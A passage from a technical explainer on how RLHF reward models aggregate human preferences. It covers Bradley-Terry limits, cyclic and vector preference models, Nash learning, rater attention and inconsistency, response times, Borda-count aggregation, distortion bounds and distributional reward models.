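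The mistake can carry over into training. If the starting model gives the three messages equal probability, equal scores keep the probability of "dog" at one third, although half of people want it. An opinion with many possible wordings can take probability away from one with few. The paper argues that such estimates can give a policy an incentive to produce undesirable messages.

Adding a third answer can even reverse the order in which a reward model ranks the other two. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. If developers compare only A and C, C wins by three votes to two and scores 0.41 higher. If they add B and compare all the pairs equally often, A scores 0.31 higher than C, because all five raters prefer A to B but only three prefer C to B. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer A to C, although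 only 40% do and no rater has changed their mind. One could still defend A as a compromise, since two raters put C last and nobody puts A last.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces such a reversal in a simulation. With two options, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the one that most raters preferred. When the researchers added a third option, RLHF gave almost all of it to the other original option.

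When raters rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did, their judgment of each answer may depend on the others. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot represent this effect.

### Replacing the score with a vector

One way to represent cycles is to give each answer several numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) calls this a general preference model. In the simplest version, the network gives each answer two coordinates, x and y, and computes the log-odds that A beats B as

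s(A, B) = x(A) · y(B) − y(A) · x(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. With longer vectors, the formula is s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ W v(B), where W is a skew-symmetric matrix (swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign).

Two coordinates are enough for the three-rater cycle:

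| Answer | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0 |
| B | −0.45 | 0.77 |
| C | −0.45 | −0.77 |

The three answers, drawn as arrows from the origin, point 120 degrees apart. The formula gives log-odds of about 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each corresponds to a 67% preference, and no single score could reproduce all three.

A network that takes two answers as input together can also learn cyclic preferences, but it has to run once for every pair. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 runs, whereas the vector model needs only ten, one to compute each answer's vector.

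*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vector model cannot always represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than all three answers in the cycle. In two dimensions, an arrow beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The three arrows are spread too widely around the circle to fit within half a turn, so no fourth arrow can beat them all. Extra dimensions solve this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle has the same problem.

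Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the vector formula:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

The vector part has a limited size, so a high enough score lets D win. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the best hybrid model built on a small Gemma language model averaged 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best pure vector model. With a larger Llama model, the hybrid averaged 71.0% and the other two both averaged 70.1%. These gains of about one point over the best alternative were uneven. The Llama hybrid scored higher than Bradley-Terry on factuality (68.4% against 64.6%) but lower on mathematics (60.1% against 64.5%).

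### Nash learning from human feedback

Without a single score, developers need another training target for the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a game between two policies. A preference model first learns the probability that one answer beats another. Each policy then answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that its answer wins. The aim is to find a policy that wins as often as possible against its strongest opponent. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium.

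In the three-rater cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two times in three to a policy that always gives C. The Nash equilibrium is a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, which wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Against a policy that always gives A, for example, it wins 1/2 of the time when it gives A, 1/3 when it gives B and 2/3 when it gives C, which averages 1/2.

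Developers can approximate the equilibrium through self-play. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other answers. Training then raises the probability of the answers that win more than half the time. When preferences form a cycle, the policy may move from A to C, then to B and back to A. Huang and colleagues therefore prove convergence for the average of the policies from all rounds.

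Liu and colleagues show that, without a drift penalty or ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In the five-rater example, Nash learning always gives C, while RLHF under strong optimisation pressure gives A. If no answer beats all the others, the Nash policy mixes at least three, which can preserve some minority preferences. The simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* used a voting rule that also selects an unbeaten mixture, and adding the third option did not change the result.

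How much Nash learning and RLHF differ in practice depends on the size of the cyclic part. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) analyses the game with a drift penalty. When the payoff is the log-odds of winning, the two methods produce the same policy if Bradley-Terry scores fit those log-odds exactly. If there is a small cyclic part, the policies differ by an amount roughly proportional to it. With departures from Bradley-Terry as small as those in the Chatbot Arena votes, the difference should be small too.

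Koriyama and Liang also question whether preparing for the strongest opponent is too pessimistic a goal for training a language model. Winning comparisons does not guarantee the highest average benefit to raters, because a win does not show how much better the answer was.

General preference models and Nash learning can represent raters' choices more faithfully than a single score can, including choices that rest on mistakes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a model may predict the observed preferences without revealing the underlying difference in value. In the three-rater cycle, the Nash policy gives a third of users answer C, the false claim that antibiotics shorten a cold. If a second rater shared that belief and ranked C first, C would beat both correct answers, and the Nash policy would give it every time.

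## What a rater's choice measures

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers to the antibiotics question. The answers may be equally good. Or one may be much better in a way that raters would notice only by checking a medical reference, so most guess. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers the same score in both cases.

### Close answers and hidden differences

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* covers both cases with one formula. Each answer has a value, which is what a careful rater would give it after considering everything relevant to the developer's criterion. The log-odds that raters prefer A to C are then

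default + a × (value of A − value of C)

The attention multiplier a is the share of the real difference in value between two answers that affects the rater's choice. If a is 0, the choice does not depend on that difference. The default is a tendency to choose one answer for reasons other than its value, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory of how people decide what is worth finding out. A rater gains from picking the better answer but has to spend effort to learn which one it is. If the rater balances the gain against the effort as well as possible, the theory gives choice probabilities of this form, with a equal to one divided by the effort required per unit of information. Doubling the effort needed to check a claim would halve a. The paper uses the theory to motivate the formula and does not claim to derive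 raters' behaviour from it.

If the default is zero and 60% of raters prefer A to C, the log-odds of preferring A are 0.41. The difference in value between A and C could be 0.41 if a = 1, or 4.1 if a = 0.1, but a reward model gives a score difference of 0.41 in both cases.

This is harmless if a is the same for every pair, because it then multiplies all the scores by the same number. But attention varies even in very simple tasks. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the real differences were known. The multiplier ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants.

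How much people agree when they compare texts may also depend on the kind of difference they are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of answers were. The rank correlation between two people's ratings was 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning.

Defaults can mislead a reward model without worsening its fit. Suppose the short answer A is better than the long answer B by 1, a is 0.2, and raters lean towards long answers by 0.4. The log-odds of B over A are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so 55% of raters prefer B, as in the worked example. If the same lean applies to every pair, Bradley-Terry scores fit the choices perfectly and the cycle test detects no problem.

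### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

When attention varies between pairs, a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even though most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Let the values of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults. Suppose that B explains why antibiotics do not work on colds, so raters who compare B with C easily see the error in C. A only states the conclusion, so raters who compare A with C often miss it. With a small number e to set the scale, the example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* is as follows:

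| Pair | Difference in value | a | Log-odds | Share if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% |

Fix C's score at 0 and call the other two scores r(A) and r(B). If raters compare the pairs equally often and e is small, the best Bradley-Terry fit minimises the squared errors in the log-odds:

(r(A) − r(B) − e)² + (r(A) − e)² + (r(B) − 5e)²

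Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2e and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4e. The solution is r(A) = 8/3 e and r(B) = 10/3 e, so B ranks first.

B scores high because its lopsided win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The reversal can also occur when e is larger. With e = 0.4, the exact fit scores A at 0.98 and B at 1.11, so it predicts that 47% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do.

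Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would rank every pair correctly, but training fits the scores to the choice probabilities as closely as possible, and the best fit ranks A and B in the wrong order.

### Why more labels do not help

One might hope to recover the values by collecting more comparisons or fitting a larger network. But many combinations of value, attention and default lead to the same choices. Each of these rows predicts that 60% of raters prefer A to C:

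| Value of A minus value of C | a | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | any | 0.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

In the last row, C is the better answer. A million more votes would make the 60% figure more precise but would still be consistent with all four rows.

The general proof works the same way. For any values and multipliers, the formula reproduces every choice probability if the default for each pair equals its observed log-odds minus the multiplier *a* times the difference in value. Ruling out defaults narrows the possibilities, but any values that agree with the majorities still fit if *a* for each pair equals the log-odds divided by the difference in value. A developer can assume that some explanations are more plausible than others, but cannot use the votes to test that assumption.

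Low attention is expensive even when a is known and there is no default. Suppose that a developer wants to find out whether A is better than C by a certain gap or worse by the same gap. The number of labels must be at least

4 × (1 − 2 × error rate)² / (a² × gap²)

For an error rate of 5% and a gap of 1, any method needs at least about 3 labels when a = 1 and 324 when a = 0.1. No number of labels is enough when a = 0. A simple majority vote would need 11 labels when a = 1 and about 1,100 when a = 0.1.

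Developers who collect more votes on pairs that split raters evenly are paying for nearly random votes if the split comes from low attention. Such pairs seem a sensible choice under Bradley-Terry because a label is most informative about the score gap when raters are evenly split.

### Answers without opinions

The attention formula assumes that a careful rater would have a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check this assumption before asking how to combine raters' views. They draw on sixty years of research into how people answer survey questions.

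In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Converse suggested that many people had no opinion and answered anyway, and later called such answers "non-attitudes". People may do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

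Converse tested a simple model in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. This prediction held almost perfectly for a question about electric power and housing, and roughly for the others.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* examined the same interviews and rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30% of the public had true attitudes. It argued that answers can vary over time even when people have attitudes. Converse's test cannot rule this out, because people with real but wavering opinions also pass it. Someone who leans towards "yes" and says it 80% of the time is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes, so the direction of the switch does not reveal which way they lean.

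The same ambiguity appears in comparisons of chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs and judged them again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of pairs. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but fixed preferences would have produced a figure well above 68%.

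We would see this result if people had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, or if they leaned towards one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model is well suited to the second case because it treats choices as noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on.

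Random answers make score gaps smaller. If 30% of raters have no opinion and choose between A and B at random, and 90% of the rest prefer A, A's share of the choices falls from 90% to 78% and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. An even split can therefore also mean that hardly any raters have an opinion.

Developers may not notice when wrong labels weaken a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. A rater who chooses at random is wrong half the time, so 30% random labels do about as much damage as 15% reversed ones.

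Wu also found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are least consistent on close pairs, but their inconsistency makes labels random rather than systematically wrong, so it probably does less harm than the reversals in this experiment.

### Preferences that form during the comparison

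People can also form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In experiments Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent.

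People may not know what influenced their choices. Wu recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose between two photographs of faces, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

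Wu repeated this with comparisons of AI answers. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

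The experiment is evidence against using raters' explanations to check their choices, but it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, the page no longer showed both answers, and some explanations fitted the original answer better than the one on the page.

When a preference is constructed, the default and the multiplier in the attention formula depend on the context. A rater who has just read a curt answer may notice answer B's friendly tone, while one who has just read a rambling answer may notice B's length. Both raters are responding to something real about B, but either might choose differently in another context.

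### Different readings of the question

A rater can consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Survey researchers call this a failure of measurement invariance. Repeating the question does not reveal the problem, because each rater interprets it the same way each time. Interviews with raters can reveal it, as can statistical tests of whether an item works differently in different groups.

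Small changes in the instructions can also affect how much annotators agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators had confirmed that the two versions described the same task. The paper's own study, with ten annotators, found a similar drop of 0.07.

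Developers can misread what raters are judging in tasks with many steps. Most earlier work on such tasks assumed that people prefer the sequence of actions with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared this with the assumption that people judge how far each sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. For example, a clip of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit can have a higher total reward than a clip of a car scraping the wall as it escapes a crash, even though the second shows better driving. In a simple grid-based game, the decision-based assumption predicted people's choices better, and reward functions learned under it produced policies that matched people's preferences more closely.

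### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rate how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Both datasets contain ratings rather than choices between two answers, so the scale may cause some of the inconsistency, as Bradley found with tasting panels.

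Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled preference. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these figures do not show how common non-attitudes are. They also inferred the categories from the content. For example, they counted a large change in the rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it.

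PluriHarms compared ratings of seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words, though a rater could reasonably see a difference between the requests in some pairs. For those three, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same thing. Large differences were much rarer, at 5%, for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

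To find out whether inconsistency affects majority decisions, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they compared the spread of ratings within a theme with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings. Most people's ratings varied less within a theme than in the random groups. People whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did.

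The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent people shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. However, 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by only about half as much. The detailed results come from simulated panels of five, in which the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The researchers do not show how 18.6% follows from these counts.

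It is also unclear whether the more consistent raters were better judges. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe requests within a theme will give widely spread scores and count as inconsistent, while one who rates nearly everything close to 100 will count as consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The results show that the choice of raters changes the labels, but they don't establish which labels are right.

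Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that all RLHF data have these problems. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract policy question. They are more concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Repeating and rewording comparisons

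The simplest check is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels bought at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording 10 to 15% of items to find those where the wording changes the judgement, and letting raters reply "unsure". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the two answers in its repeated pairs, which also tests for a habit of favouring one side, and included pairs of identical answers to catch inattention.

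Such checks can find unstable labels, but there is little evidence on what to do with them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the pairs in which people had called one option "much better". Its reward model predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. But the researchers tested it only on these pairs, so the result does not show that dropping the others helped.

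Filtering can also remove pairs in which one answer is much better but the rater cannot tell which. For example, a rater who does not know whether a medical claim is true may choose differently the second time, so the pair is removed because its label is noisy.

### Response times as a sign of strength

Raters tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one answer and slowly when they are torn. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology that explains both the choice and the time it takes. A rater gathers noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the gap between the two. The rater chooses once the evidence for either answer reaches a threshold. The model implies that

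probability of choosing the better answer = σ(2 × threshold × gap)

average time = threshold × tanh(threshold × gap) / gap

The choice probabilities are those of a Bradley-Terry model, but the times add information:

| Case | Gap | Threshold | Share choosing the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close answers, careful raters | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Clear difference, hasty raters | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.04 |
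| Clear difference, careful raters | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Very large difference, careful raters | 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The first two cases produce the same votes, but the hasty raters are 25 times faster. Response times are also useful when nearly everyone agrees, because the votes then hardly change as the gap grows. Sawarni and colleagues show that for simple reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times greatly reduces it. Their experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data.

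The experiment with tilted bars supports the basic idea. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reports that average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time carried about 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while one choice carried only 0.0001 bits. But the participants could see the bars. Although response times can reveal haste, they may not reveal a difference that the rater cannot detect. For example, a careful rater who does not know whether antibiotics shorten a cold may take a long time and still choose at random, just as if the two answers were equally good.

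Response times are harder to use with real text, because people read at different speeds and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups, such as choices by the same person. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83% as much data.

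The method did poorly with real response times. The researchers tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Using the stated strengths instead of response times raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs.

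Agreement is therefore the best-supported of these signals, but it requires several labels per pair and does not account for differences that most raters miss. If raters split evenly because few of them can spot a false claim, ResponseRank treats the preference as weak, as Bradley-Terry does.

Developers can instead try to raise raters' attention, for example by giving them more time, a reference to check or help from an AI system. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the minimum number of labels from 324 to 81, according to the formula. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* leaves it to future experiments to measure how much each kind of help raises a.

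## Many raters and many criteria in one number

Careful, consistent raters can still disagree with each other. A nurse may prefer a short answer about antibiotics, while a worried parent prefers a long one. The reward model is trained on the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not on who chose or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was told to apply, or a passing mood. Because the reward model must still give each answer one score, training combines choices made in different contexts according to a definite rule.

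### The Borda count

An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda counts. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The loss is lowest when, for every answer A,

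sum over other answers X of σ(r(A) − r(X)) = sum over other answers X of (share of raters who prefer A to X)

The fit therefore predicts the right total of wins for each answer, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, because σ always rises with the score, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their real totals, which is the order of their Borda counts.

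In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equation back to Zermelo and give a version for pools in which some answers are more common than others. If developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same pool, each opponent counts in proportion to how common it is.

Suppose three of five raters want a correct answer, preferably a short one, and rank the antibiotics answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other two want a full explanation and rank them B, C, A.

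| Answer | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both other answers head to head, but B's unanimous win over C gives it the highest Borda count and so the highest score. This is Liu and colleagues' five-rater example with the letters changed, and the Borda count explains the reversal they found. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

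Under the weighted version, B outranks A only if wrong answers like C make up more than a fifth of the pool. If the developers improve the starting model so that it makes this mistake less often, A can overtake B.

The ranking also depends on how developers prepare the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Under that rule, A comes first with two wins.

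Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If two of the three raters who favour A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 50% and A comes first with 60%. To promote one correct answer, they have to vote for a false answer over another correct one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive but do not measure how often raters act on it. A contractor who sees a few random pairs would find it hard to do this on purpose.

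The Borda count favours compromises such as B, which most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that such a rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Real reward models cannot set each answer's score independently, which weakens even the basic guarantee that an answer every rater prefers will score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof for reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. For some sets of answers, such a model ranks an answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. The model uses the same weights for every comparison, so the weights that best fit the data overall can rank a unanimous pair the wrong way.

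### Strong and weak preferences

The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Some illustrative numbers show the problem:

| | 80% of users | 20% of users | Average utility |
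|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the aid information | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Include it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |

Including the information is better on average, because it makes the answer slightly worse for most users but much better for the rest. But if each user picks the answer with the higher utility, the answer without the information wins 80% of the comparisons and scores 1.39 higher. With an optimisation pressure of k = 1, training multiplies the odds of leaving the information out by four.

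An answer's Borda count can equivalently be defined as its average percentile across raters, with each percentile calculated among all the answers in the pool using that rater's own utilities. An answer at the bottom of someone's list therefore gets the same percentile whether it slightly annoys them or loses them a place at college. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can be an advantage, since a method that followed utility exactly would give great influence to a small group with extreme preferences.

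They also show that the scores generally do rank answers by average utility if utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer. The aid example doesn't meet this condition because users' utilities for leaving the information out range from 0 to 1, while those for including it range only from 0.9 to 1.

Fitting the scores in another way would not fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from such comparisons will, for some population, fail to rank answers correctly by average utility, no matter how many comparisons it has. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a method that recovers the direction of average utility, but only under further assumptions about how preferences vary.

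### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

They take the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 2 means the policy always achieves at least half of what was possible. In the aid example, a policy that always leaves the information out achieves 0.80 instead of 0.92, a ratio of 1.15.

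In their model every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes noisy choices:

probability that a user prefers A to B = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here β measures how sharply choices follow utility. Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the drift penalty. Noise helps, as in the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, because it makes weak preferences look different from strong ones. In the aid example, leaving the information out wins 47% of comparisons if β = 1, 58% if β = 10, and nearly 80% if β is very large. As β grows, the votes carry less information about the strength of preferences, and the possible loss increases.

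The bounds use the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about β/2 when β is large.

| Method | Worst-case distortion with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user and many possible answers | At least D |
| Nash learning, with or without a limit on drift | D |
| RLHF without a limit on drift | At most D², and at least about β when β is large |
| RLHF with a limit on drift | Can grow exponentially with β |

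At β = 10, D is 5 and D² is 25. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win comparisons against its strongest opponent, therefore has the best possible guarantee.

A small example shows why no method can avoid some loss. Let β = 5, and suppose that 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The first group votes for the special answer almost every time, while the much larger second group votes nearly at random, leaning slightly against it. As a result, every pair splits evenly, and no method can use the votes to tell the special answer from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.025 and theirs is only 0.010.

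The exponential result for RLHF requires a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model writes. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer Z, which the starting model almost never writes. It usually writes X or Y. Most users value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one user in 5,000 values Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. With β = 10, both X and Y almost always lose to Z, but the votes of those rare users make Y lose slightly less often than X, so Y gets a higher score. The drift limit keeps the policy from moving to Z, so RLHF chooses Y, whose average utility is 1/500 of X's. Nash learning would use the direct comparison, in which X beats Y 73% of the time.

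Developers usually collect comparisons of answers from the starting model or one like it, which makes such an extreme mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips the scores, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title of their paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. All these bounds describe worst cases, so they do not measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

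Nash learning's better guarantee would not help the low-income students. If β is large, a response that leaves out the information wins most comparisons, so Nash learning selects it too. A good average can also hide a bad result for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether a method can give the same guarantee to several groups at once, if developers name the groups in advance.

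Another remedy is to collect more comparisons from each rater. With only one comparison per person, developers cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences under mild conditions. This requires developers to record which choices came from the same rater, information that a standard reward model ignores.

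### Criteria traded at an unstated rate

A single rater also has to combine several criteria. An answer can be accurate but rude, or friendly but too long. The rater weighs these qualities when choosing between two answers, but the data records only the choice. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum, with 0.41 for being correct and 0.20 for each extra paragraph. A false answer with three extra paragraphs then scores higher than a correct answer without them, if they are otherwise equal. This trade-off comes from the raters' choices rather than from a deliberate decision.

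Written instructions only partly determine how to weigh the criteria. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact, and should prefer an answer that challenges a false premise. By these rules, raters should prefer both A and B to C. But the ranking doesn't specify how much better the formatting must be to offset a small inaccuracy, and the reward model requires a number for that trade-off.

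Developers sometimes combine criteria by pooling datasets. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of Anthropic's public dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. If a reward model is trained on both halves without labels identifying them, the criterion becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They paired each prompt with a safe answer and a harmful one, then counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

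| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness almost never preferred the harmful answer, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The pooled model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, often because the harmless answer was a refusal and therefore less helpful.

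### A distribution instead of a score

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and predicts

probability that A beats B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

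where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. The version in the table assigns a probability to each of several fixed utility levels. The spread is meant to capture disagreement between contexts, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

A developer can then penalise answers on which contexts disagree. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is good by one criterion and bad by the other, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st-percentile utility is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal. A risk-averse developer who ranks answers by that percentile therefore prefers the refusal.

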